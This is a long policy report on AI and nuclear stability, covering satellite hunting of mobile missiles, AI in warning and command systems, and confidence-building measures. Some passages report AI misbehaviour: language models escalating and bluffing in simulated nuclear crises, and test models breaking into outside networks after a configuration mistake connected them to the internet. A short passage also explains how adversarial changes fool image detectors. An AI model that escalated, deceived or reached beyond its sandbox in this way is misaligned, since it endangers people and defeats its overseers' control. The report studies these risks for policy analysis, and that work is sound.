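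The owner of the missiles can make the task harder. Decoys are a familiar method, but they are awkward under a treaty because a dummy launcher makes its owner appear to have more than the limit allows. Disguising real launchers hides them from both inspectors and attackers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated truck, one of hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads.

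Small "adversarial" changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers have done the same with physical objects, such as stop signs altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker does not need to see the detector's code, because a pattern that fools one network often fools others. The attacker can train a substitute network and practise on that. In 2020 researchers broke 13 proposed defences, but they found no single attack that worked against all of them. Fooling a satellite detector would be harder than altering a digital image, because paint on a truck has to work from many angles and may not change a radar echo.

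Generative AI can produce a convincing satellite image of a base that does not exist, or edit the launchers out of a real image. Governments have tried cruder methods. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that independent analysts later judged to be doctored.

Forgery is less of a problem for a government using its own satellites, since it controls the data from the camera onward. It matters more for the commercial pictures that both Morić and Korda and UNIDIR want to use, which governments could publish as evidence without revealing what their spy satellites can do. An analyst can compare a suspect picture with another company's picture from the same day, check the shadows against the position of the sun, or ask for a digital signature that the satellite operator added on receiving the data.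 A state that has cheated can also dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake.

### The case that missiles can no longer hide

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, as in a concrete silo, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argued that technology is undermining both methods. Accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, in some cases with small nuclear weapons that would kill far fewer civilians. Better sensors threaten mobile weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but its sensors were much poorer than today's. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons, meaning those aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces, and avoid reducing its arsenal.

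A disarming strike requires far better detection than checking a treaty does. An inspector needs to find only enough launchers to prove a violation, whereas an attacker has to find nearly all of them.

### Two hundred launchers among 100,000 trucks

Suppose a country has 100,000 large trucks, of which 200 are missile launchers of similar size and shape. A detector recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other trucks. On average, it will flag 190 launchers and 998 ordinary trucks, so only about one flag in six is correct, and it will miss ten launchers. If missing one launcher does not change its chance of missing another, the chance of finding all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 0.004 per cent.

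This detector is very good for checking a treaty. If the limit is 150 launchers, analysts can spend weeks examining the 1,188 flagged vehicles with sharper images and other intelligence, and should end up with about 190 launchers, 40 over the limit. Even a much worse detector could be useful. If a state hides ten launchers beyond those it declares, a detector that recognises only 30 per cent of hidden launchers has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

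An attacker would have to worry about the ten launchers the detector missed, each of which could destroy a city. To have an even chance of finding all 200 in one search, the detector would need to recognise 99.65 per cent of launchers. The attacker also could not spend weeks sorting out the false leads, because the trucks would keep moving.

An attacker has a much better chance of identifying missile launchers if satellites can follow each truck and examine it several times, and analysts treat it as a launcher only if the detector flags it in most of those looks.

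| Rule | Launchers missed, on average | False leads | Chance of finding all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 10 | 998 | 0.004% |
| Two flags in three looks | 1.5 | 30 | 23% |
| Three flags in five looks | 0.2 | 1 | 79% |

These figures assume that errors are also independent from one look to the next, and in practice they often would not be. If ten of the 200 launchers are in tunnels, the detector will miss the same ten on every look, and the chance of finding all 200 is zero.

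Correlated errors can also help the attacker. If all the launchers look alike, a detector might recognise either nearly all of them or hardly any. In the extreme case, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. It still misses ten on average, but the chance of finding them all is 95 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if errors were independent. The attacker could not know which case applied without testing the detector against launchers in their wartime disguise. The defender could not know either, and might well assume that the detector would find every launcher.

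### From finding a launcher to destroying it

Observing every truck several times would be expensive. Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both about 30 per cent of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather in 2021 at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once for only 64 hours in the year.

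Radar avoids this problem. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching a given area 75 per cent of the time, at a resolution of one metre, would take 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. But each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the 2007 study, so matching one would still cost $500 million to $1 billion. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the ground persistently.

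The attacker's missiles would then take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, during which a launcher truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 17 to 33 kilometres. The attacker could bombard everywhere the truck might have gone, which would take up to a dozen warheads if it is confined to one road and several dozen if it can turn onto others. At a dozen each, the 190 real launchers in the example would require 2,280 warheads, more than the roughly 1,770 the United States deploys. The attacker could instead send new target positions to missiles in flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles, partly because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

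Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied an American plan for radar satellites and doubted that the satellites could track China's mobile missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he did not think the missiles were certain to survive an attack, given the size of the American arsenal. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods for hunting them as evolving in response to each other. A calculation based on today's launch trucks and detectors may therefore not hold for long.

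The fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 provided some evidence about finding hidden missiles. Israel said it had destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles and the next ones only tens, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled attack drones into the country, so satellites and software explain only part of this result. It was a remarkable success against conventional missiles, but it would have been a disaster against nuclear ones because two-thirds of the launchers were left.

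CSIS also ran a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang with estimates of China's forces in 2025 and 2035. An American nuclear strike today would probably destroy all of China's silos, and few mobile launchers would survive if they were still at their peacetime bases. If American surveillance keeps improving, a strike in the 2030s on a larger Chinese force at high alert could leave at most 22 mobile launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still considers an attack dangerous, partly because it would use up warheads the United States needs to deter Russia. Thirty warheads could also destroy many American cities. The results depend on assumed chances of detection, which outsiders cannot check.

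The peacetime result hardly depends on AI, because everyone knows where the bases are. China could protect its launchers by sending them out in a crisis, but satellites might see them preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an adversary who expected war might then attack before the launchers could disperse. Better surveillance could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it never let anyone track a launcher on the road.

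### Missile submarines

Submarines at sea are much harder to find than trucks. AI is most promising in passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, because software can learn to pick out faint sounds from the background of waves, ships and animals. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) also examined quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and concluded that only AI for passive sonar would improve detection. He called the gains evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

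Physics explains some of his confidence. A fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. American submarines can also hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) expects that hunting them would be enormously expensive and the result highly uncertain.

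Others are more worried. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues argued in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping these submarines hidden may become impossible. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, predicted that the oceans might be transparent to sensors by the 2030s, with AI combining data from ships, aircraft and drones. Asia Times reports a Chinese claim that one detection system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that this would need a dense network of connected sensors, which China has not shown it has developed and tested. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that there is little public information about China's "Transparent Oceans" programme.

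The danger also depends on how noisy the submarine is. CSIS estimates that China's Type 094 is about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian missile submarines, so better sonar would threaten China's submarines first.

Sanchez's forecast covers decades in which AI may speed up research on the sensors themselves. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes this its main argument. In the mid-2030s, a country with a strong lead in AI could use it to make surveillance satellites and missile defences cheap enough to build in huge numbers. It would attack without warning, while its rival's launchers were at their bases and only a few submarines were at sea. Around 100,000 interceptors in orbit would help stop any missiles that survived. But factories and rocket launches take longer to speed up than software, and a rival would notice the interceptors going into orbit in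 time to build tunnels and more missiles, or to prepare to launch on warning.

### Limits that states could check

States might reduce these fears by limiting surveillance, but many such limits would be impossible to verify, such as a promise not to train software to find missile launchers. The software needs no special building, and a program that counts launchers for a treaty could also be used to pick targets.

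Limits on movement in space are easier to check. Each country can follow objects in orbit with telescopes and radars, so it could see a spacecraft enter one of the keep-out zones that Acton and colleagues proposed around high-altitude satellites. The zones would protect satellites used for warning and communication, but they would not stop anyone from photographing missile launchers, because satellites in much lower orbits take most of those pictures.

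A ceiling on radar satellites would address that directly, and other countries could count the satellites in orbit. Deciding which ones to count would be harder, since a commercial radar that maps floods can also follow trucks. States might instead agree to switch off their radars over certain missile patrol areas. The country below could check this with ground receivers, because radar works by transmitting signals. No similar check exists for cameras, which only collect light. Any such limit would also make it harder to verify a ceiling on mobile launchers, unless the launchers regularly returned to places where satellites could count them.

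Two countries could agree to keep submarine-hunting forces out of each other's patrol areas. Satellites and coastal radars could detect surface ships and many aircraft that broke the rule, but not the quiet attack submarines and seabed listening devices that a missile submarine's crew would most want to keep away.

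## AI in nuclear warning, advice and delivery systems

Some public evidence exists about the software used to find another country's missiles, because private companies sell similar images and software. There is very little about the AI inside a state's own warning centres and command posts. No nuclear-armed government has published a list of the AI in its nuclear forces, so outsiders depend on occasional testimony, purchasing notices and inference.

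### What governments have disclosed

The United States has disclosed the most. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, considered this a useful public commitment but also found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Both statements can be true, because Strategic Command's staff do a lot of planning and analysis outside NC3.

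*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon in June 2026. The department was more interested in intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though it was adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In August the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman III missile maintenance data held in 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. In September the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify missile threats.

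The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* goes further, stating that the integration of AI into nuclear systems is under way. That is right if "nuclear systems" includes maintenance and cyber defence, but none of this shows that a learned model already helps to judge whether an attack has begun. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that early-warning sensors and decision support will come first. The rules are also unclear. Jon Wolfsthal, the federation's director of global risk, said in 2025 that as far as his group could tell, the Pentagon had "no standing guidance" on AI in NC3 (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

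Russia has the best-known automated system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described three conditions for its use. The leadership had to switch it on during a crisis, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the crew of a deep bunker had to lose contact with the General Staff. The crew could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no crew, but the military rejected it.

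General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Outsiders can only infer how it works today. Given its age, it must have started out with hand-written rules, and no public evidence supports the popular claims that AI now runs it or that it can fire without human involvement.

Russia may not mind those claims. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump, who said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) reports survey experiments on British members of parliament and the public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out. A government can therefore gain something by hinting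 at more automation than it has.

Yarynich stressed that Perimeter was also meant to discourage hasty launches, since leaders who are sure that somebody will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American arms control officials, covers why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. One likely reason is that the United States keeps more of its warheads on submarines at sea, where they can wait for orders.

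The official record on AI in China's nuclear forces consists mainly of the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that the Chinese military has been looking to integrate language models into its command and intelligence systems, but does not tie this to nuclear forces. The Pentagon believes that China is building the satellites and radars needed for launch on warning, which would give China a reason to want faster analysis.

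Britain and France have promised human control but have not described particular uses of AI. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, a Pakistani rocket force commander, discussed AI's effect on military decision-making at a defence summit in Singapore in May 2026. It also reports that officers there warned that AI was collapsing the time for human decisions. Outsiders can learn from this what worries Pakistan's army, but not which AI systems it has installed.

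| State | Official statement | Inference | Rumour or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI will speed up decisions under human authority | Warning and decision support will get learned models first | Whether one already helps to assess warnings |
| Russia | Perimeter is on duty | Its original logic was rule-based | That AI runs it, or that it can fire without a crew |
| China | People should control nuclear use | Language models in general command work may reach nuclear staffs | Any specific use in nuclear warning |
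| Britain and France | People will keep control of nuclear weapons | Both will use AI in nearby intelligence work | Any specific use in NC3 |

### Weapons that steer themselves

Governments disclose more about new weapons, since they have to advertise them to deter an enemy. In March 2018 President Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia announced tests of both in October 2025, and its chief of staff said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. North Korea said in 2023 that it had tested an underwater nuclear drone for 59 hours, but South Korea's military suspected that the claim was exaggerated.

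A ballistic missile has no pilot either, and nobody can recall it, but it arrives within about half an hour on a predictable path. If Poseidon travels at 100 kilometres an hour, a voyage of 8,000 kilometres would take more than three days, during which it would have to correct its position and avoid obstacles with little or no radio contact. Governments could agree a ceasefire on the first day and be unable to send the weapon an order to stop. It is not publicly known whether its guidance uses machine learning.

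The arms control rules described such weapons by their physical type, and several fell outside:

- New START counted ballistic missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. Poseidon and Burevestnik are none of these. Either country could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's commission, but the other did not have to accept a limit on it.
- The INF Treaty covered ground-launched cruise missiles only up to a range of 5,500 kilometres, so an intercontinental one like Burevestnik would have been exempt even before the treaty ended in 2019.
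- Neither the 1988 launch-notification agreement nor the Hague Code requires notice of a cruise missile or underwater drone test.
- A crewless aircraft would have counted under New START if it had a range above 8,000 kilometres or carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. A shorter-range drone with a nuclear bomb would not have.

The US Air Force says its new B-21 bomber is designed to accommodate flight with or without a crew. New START would have counted it the same way in both cases, because none of the treaty's rules mentioned who or what was flying the aircraft. The B-21 is also dual-capable, meaning it can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. China's DF-26 missile is dual-capable too, and no treaty has ever counted it. An inspector could open a DF-26 and look for a nuclear warhead, but crews can change the warhead after the inspector leaves. Changing the guidance software would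 be quicker and would leave no visible sign.

New counting rules could deal with much of the problem posed by Poseidon drones, since each is about 20 metres long and needs a special submarine. States could cap the number of drones and the submarines that carry them without deciding how autonomous the drones are.

### What an alarm is worth

AI in a warning system has the same problem as AI that looks for launchers among trucks. Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good detector will be false.

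Suppose a warning centre works in eight-hour shifts. If an attack starts during a shift, the system detects it 99 per cent of the time. If there is no attack, it gives a false alarm in one shift out of 1,000, or about once a year. Let *p* be the chance, before any alarm, that an attack will start during the shift. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99*p* / [0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)].

In calm times *p* might be 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such shifts there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would mean an attack only about 1 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis *p* might rise to 1 in 100. Over 100,000 such shifts the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise 99 false alarms, so an alarm would mean an attack about 91 per cent of the time.

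The equipment, the screen and the message are identical in the two cases, and only what people believed before the alarm differs. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in effect relying on a low *p* when he dismissed the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983. Even if each alarm were 91 per cent likely to be real, a leader who fired on every one would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven.

| What raises the alarm | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
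|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 91% |
| One detector with a tenth of the false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| Two independent detectors that agree | 91% | 99.99% |
| Two detectors, plus shared software that makes both raise a false alarm once in 10,000 shifts | 9% | 99% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold is worthwhile, but adding a second detector that fails for different reasons reduces them far more. This is why the United States requires warnings to come from two sources that use different physical principles. The last row shows how easily software could undo that protection. If one model combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a fault in the model affects both at once, as faults in NORAD's shared computers did in 1979 and 1980.

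Nobody can really measure the 99 per cent figure either. Engineers can test a detector on data from missile trials, space launches and conventional wars, but no country has recorded a large nuclear attack.

### The case for better warning

Supporters of AI in early warning think it could improve both numbers in the calculation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Software could also detect odd patterns in the sensor readings and warn operators that a component is failing.

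The last idea fits the history best. In June 1980 a faulty chip made warning screens show missiles that no sensor had detected. A program that compared the display with the sensor data could have flagged the error at once, though a simple hand-written rule could have done the same.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* takes a gloomier view of the November 1979 alarm, arguing that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have judged it to be a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies everything a real attack would. But the AI would have had grounds to reject the alarm if it had read the raw sensor data, as the officers did, rather than only the corrupted computer's output. The article also accepts that AI could help to resolve conflicting signals faster.

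Speed matters because any minute the staff save could go to the president. After a submarine launch close to the coast, only about seven minutes might remain for everything. Shortening the emergency conference by two minutes would give the president that much longer to think or to ask for another check. But AI could not shorten the wait for the radar, because the missile has to rise into its beam first.

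It is less certain that leaders would get to keep the time gained. If both sides use AI to plan and move their conventional forces faster, events will also move faster, as the officers in Singapore feared. Shanahan sees clear value in AI for weapon safety and warhead design, but thinks the risks of a much faster nuclear timetable probably outweigh the benefits. Agahi objects that software may detect a launch very well but lack the political context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

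These objections are weakest against tools that only try to disprove an alarm. If such a tool can delay or cancel a warning but never raise or strengthen one, its false positives weaken deterrence a little and its successes could prevent a war. A military that fears missing a real attack may not want to buy such a tool, and an enemy who learned to fool it could hide a launch. But it would at least give operators a reason to recheck the alarm.

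### Experiments on trusting machines

The benefits also depend on operators noticing when the software is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experimenters varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, and measured how often people changed their answers.

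People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and more favourable descriptions of the AI also made people more likely to follow its advice, while confidence in their own ability made them less likely to.

The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake, and aircraft recognition is much simpler than assessing a missile attack. Warning officers train for years and know that false alarms happen. Even so, the curve suggests that a short course on AI could do some harm by moving officers from distrusting it to trusting it too much.

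Newer research covers language models, which give advice in fluent prose. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study in which people spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot that tended to agree with users gave them false confidence in their existing views. Defense One also quotes a warning that such tools may discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that helps to identify rare exceptions. Petrov relied partly on such a feeling in 1983.

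### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have used language models instead of people to play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight invented countries, all run by copies of the same model. Each day for 14 days, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The researchers scored each action for severity, up to 60 for nuclear use, and ran the games with five models.

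All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and some built up their arms even when the scenario began peacefully. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its stated reason for one strike was that it had the weapons and should use them. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

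In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, so Payne could observe bluffing. To imitate accidents, the programme sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

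At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon for use on or near the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (the 95 per cent reported in headlines). Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave way substantially, though the list of options allowed it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it knew there was a deadline. That last result may be the most useful, because it shows that a detail of the instructions can greatly change the advice.

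AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. This is a fair criticism of the headlines. No government is known to be considering giving a language model the role of head of state, and real leaders have advisers, allies and families. The models in Payne's games had only the information the designers wrote for them, could choose only from a list of options, and faced no consequences if a city was destroyed. They may also have treated the exercise as fiction, where crises tend to end in explosions. Payne had no human players in the same games, so there is no human result to compare with the 95 per cent figure.

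In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared the responses of AI models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on a good deal, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed markedly with the scenario.

Simulations are therefore weak evidence of how often a real command would use nuclear weapons. Shanahan doubts that any model or exercise can capture the whole American nuclear command system in a real crisis. Simulations are better evidence of the advice a language model might give. A staff officer who asked one for options would be using it in roughly the way these researchers did, and might get a list that favours force for reasons nobody can trace.

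### What commanders come to believe

Shanahan returned to the subject at a meeting in Washington on 11 September 2026. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) said the greatest danger may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", speeding up their decisions and acting on their behalf, rather than from an AI with authority over nuclear weapons.

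Shanahan's reasoning, most of which he set out a year earlier, starts from the number of systems in and around NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more sensors, networks and intelligence programmes feed information in from outside. A government can keep AI out of NC3 itself and still use it throughout these outside sources. An error there can pass through several summaries before it reaches a president's advisers, who may not know that AI was involved. A rival could also plant errors, for instance with a fabricated recording of a general. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

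In the 2026 speech he added a risk he called "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term seems to describe people who learn about events only through AI and so have no separate source to check it against.

AI can raise the risk of a mistaken launch even if the warning system contains none. In the false-alarm calculation, an alarm means a 1 per cent chance of attack to a leader who thinks war very unlikely, and a 91 per cent chance to one who has been reading for a week that the enemy is preparing to strike. If a language model wrote those reports and got them wrong, its errors would do more to cause a launch than any likely satellite fault.

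A week after the speech, CNN reported a case similar to those Shanahan had in mind. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

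The story rests on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", which is hard to judge, since China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. People also caught the mistake in time. But a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would not have covered this case, because the chatbot had no connection to any nuclear system and an analyst was using it in the ordinary way. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that the model was "under direct human supervision" throughout.

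Agahi's worse example from the same war is the American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people. She attributes it to reliance on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The error involving the ship is a clearer example because officials traced it to a chatbot.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) supports Shanahan's emphasis, arguing that AI's military effects depend less on what any one model can do than on how an organisation fits it into training, doctrine and routine. If that is right, a better model would not by itself have prevented the ship incident, but a rule requiring a second analyst to confirm the cargo from another source might have.

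Such rules depend on knowing where the AI is and what it can reach, and disclosures in 2026 suggest that even its makers do not always know. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. None of this involved nuclear weapons, and a military network has stronger barriers than a company's test environment. But the companies sincerely believed that their models were isolated, and a government could make the same mistake in good faith when it assures rivals that its own nuclear systems are isolated.

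## Confidence-building measures proposed for military AI since 2018

Most proposals for making military AI less dangerous assume that rivals who agree on little else still want to avoid an unintended war. RAND published a paper in 2018 on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. In 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a study of AI and nuclear risk, and Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in the journal *Orbis* whether confidence-building measures had a role in military AI.

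Horowitz and Paul Scharre built on this research in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which compared remedies for the risks that earlier work had described. It covers the benefits and drawbacks of thirteen measures, from talks between academics to a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed bombers and submarines. Later researchers took up one idea in particular, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft much as the 1972 naval agreement did for crewed ones.

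Kahn (2022), in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, turned the nuclear part of the list into a single proposal. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom would jointly declare that a person must confirm any launch, and would keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms. Kahn argued that this would require no concessions, since people already controlled every launch. The ban might still have a large gap, because Horowitz and Scharre would exempt one-way weapons, such as missiles and torpedoes, and Russia could argue that its Poseidon drone is one of them.

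In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought AI companies into the discussion with a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some of the measures proposed in the proceedings (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), such as hotlines, came from the Cold War. Others came from the software industry: sharing incident records, watermarking AI-generated content, and publishing system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Companies could do much of this without waiting for governments. But a rival can rarely check whether a system card is accurate, and a military would have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.

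In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, worked out how existing rules for ships and aircraft would have to change for uncrewed systems. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, describes the project's workshop in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. One participant said that people had probably spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than in all the time before. If that is even roughly right, nobody has tested these proposals much.

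In July 2026 a gathering of Nobel laureates and others in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Nikita Gryazin replied in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that a treaty would take time and that governments could adopt voluntary measures in the meantime. He suggested starting with exchanges of national principles on human control, notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and procedures for reporting AI incidents. He wrote that the common purpose of the measures was to give leaders more time to decide.

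### How officials and diplomats judged the measures

The Institute for Security and Technology held workshops and a crisis exercise with senior American officials and AI researchers as part of a study for the State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) arranged the measures that participants proposed on scales of how much effort and international collaboration they would require, not how well they would work. For crisis communications, the least demanding measure was an American ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident, and the most demanding was the American, Russian and Chinese presidents talking on a shared hotline.

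The exercise revealed more about how players viewed the AI tools. They trusted human sources more than machines. They had few objections to an algorithm for limiting casualties but many to one that estimated the risk of escalation. They considered testing a top priority, and some wanted to leave the tools running during the crisis to see how accurate they were.

Actual scores come from a workshop that UNIDIR held in May 2024. Delegates from every regional group of UN members rated a list of measures for political acceptability and expected impact, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Puscas reports the averages, of which these are a selection:

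| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

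The delegates most readily accepted a strategy that each country could write on its own. They expected more benefit from agreed principles for dangerous uses, but those would involve a political commitment. They rated military talks highly for both acceptability and expected benefit. They rated the UN group poorly, perhaps because small delegations already have too many meetings. The differences are small, and Puscas calls the results illustrative. Hotlines, marking and fail-safe reviews were not on the list, so the survey provides no evidence of what governments think of them.

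### Definitions, tests and notices

The simplest measure is to exchange definitions and doctrine. Each government writes down what it means by terms such as "autonomous" and "human in the loop", and its officers explain in regular talks how their forces would use AI. This makes it less likely that one government will mistake the other's statement for a promise it did not make. Wehsener and colleagues found that even in the same workshop, AI researchers used "explainability" for a set of technical methods, while policymakers meant that an expert could tell them how a model had reached its answer. States do not need to settle every term first, since they have agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. The talks take up officials' time and reveal some doctrine, and a government could abuse them by describing a cautious doctrine that its forces do not follow.

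Testing standards address the fear that a rival is rushing unreliable systems into service, which pressures other countries to do the same. Governments would exchange their procedures, such as who must approve a system and under what conditions they test it, but not their test results. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them without sharing its own. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a rival who learns to test better will have more effective weapons. This objection is serious for attack drones but much weaker for warning systems, because a country is safer if its rival's warning software does not raise false alarms. A government could also publish a strict standard and ignore it, or use the exchange to look for weaknesses in the other side's testing.

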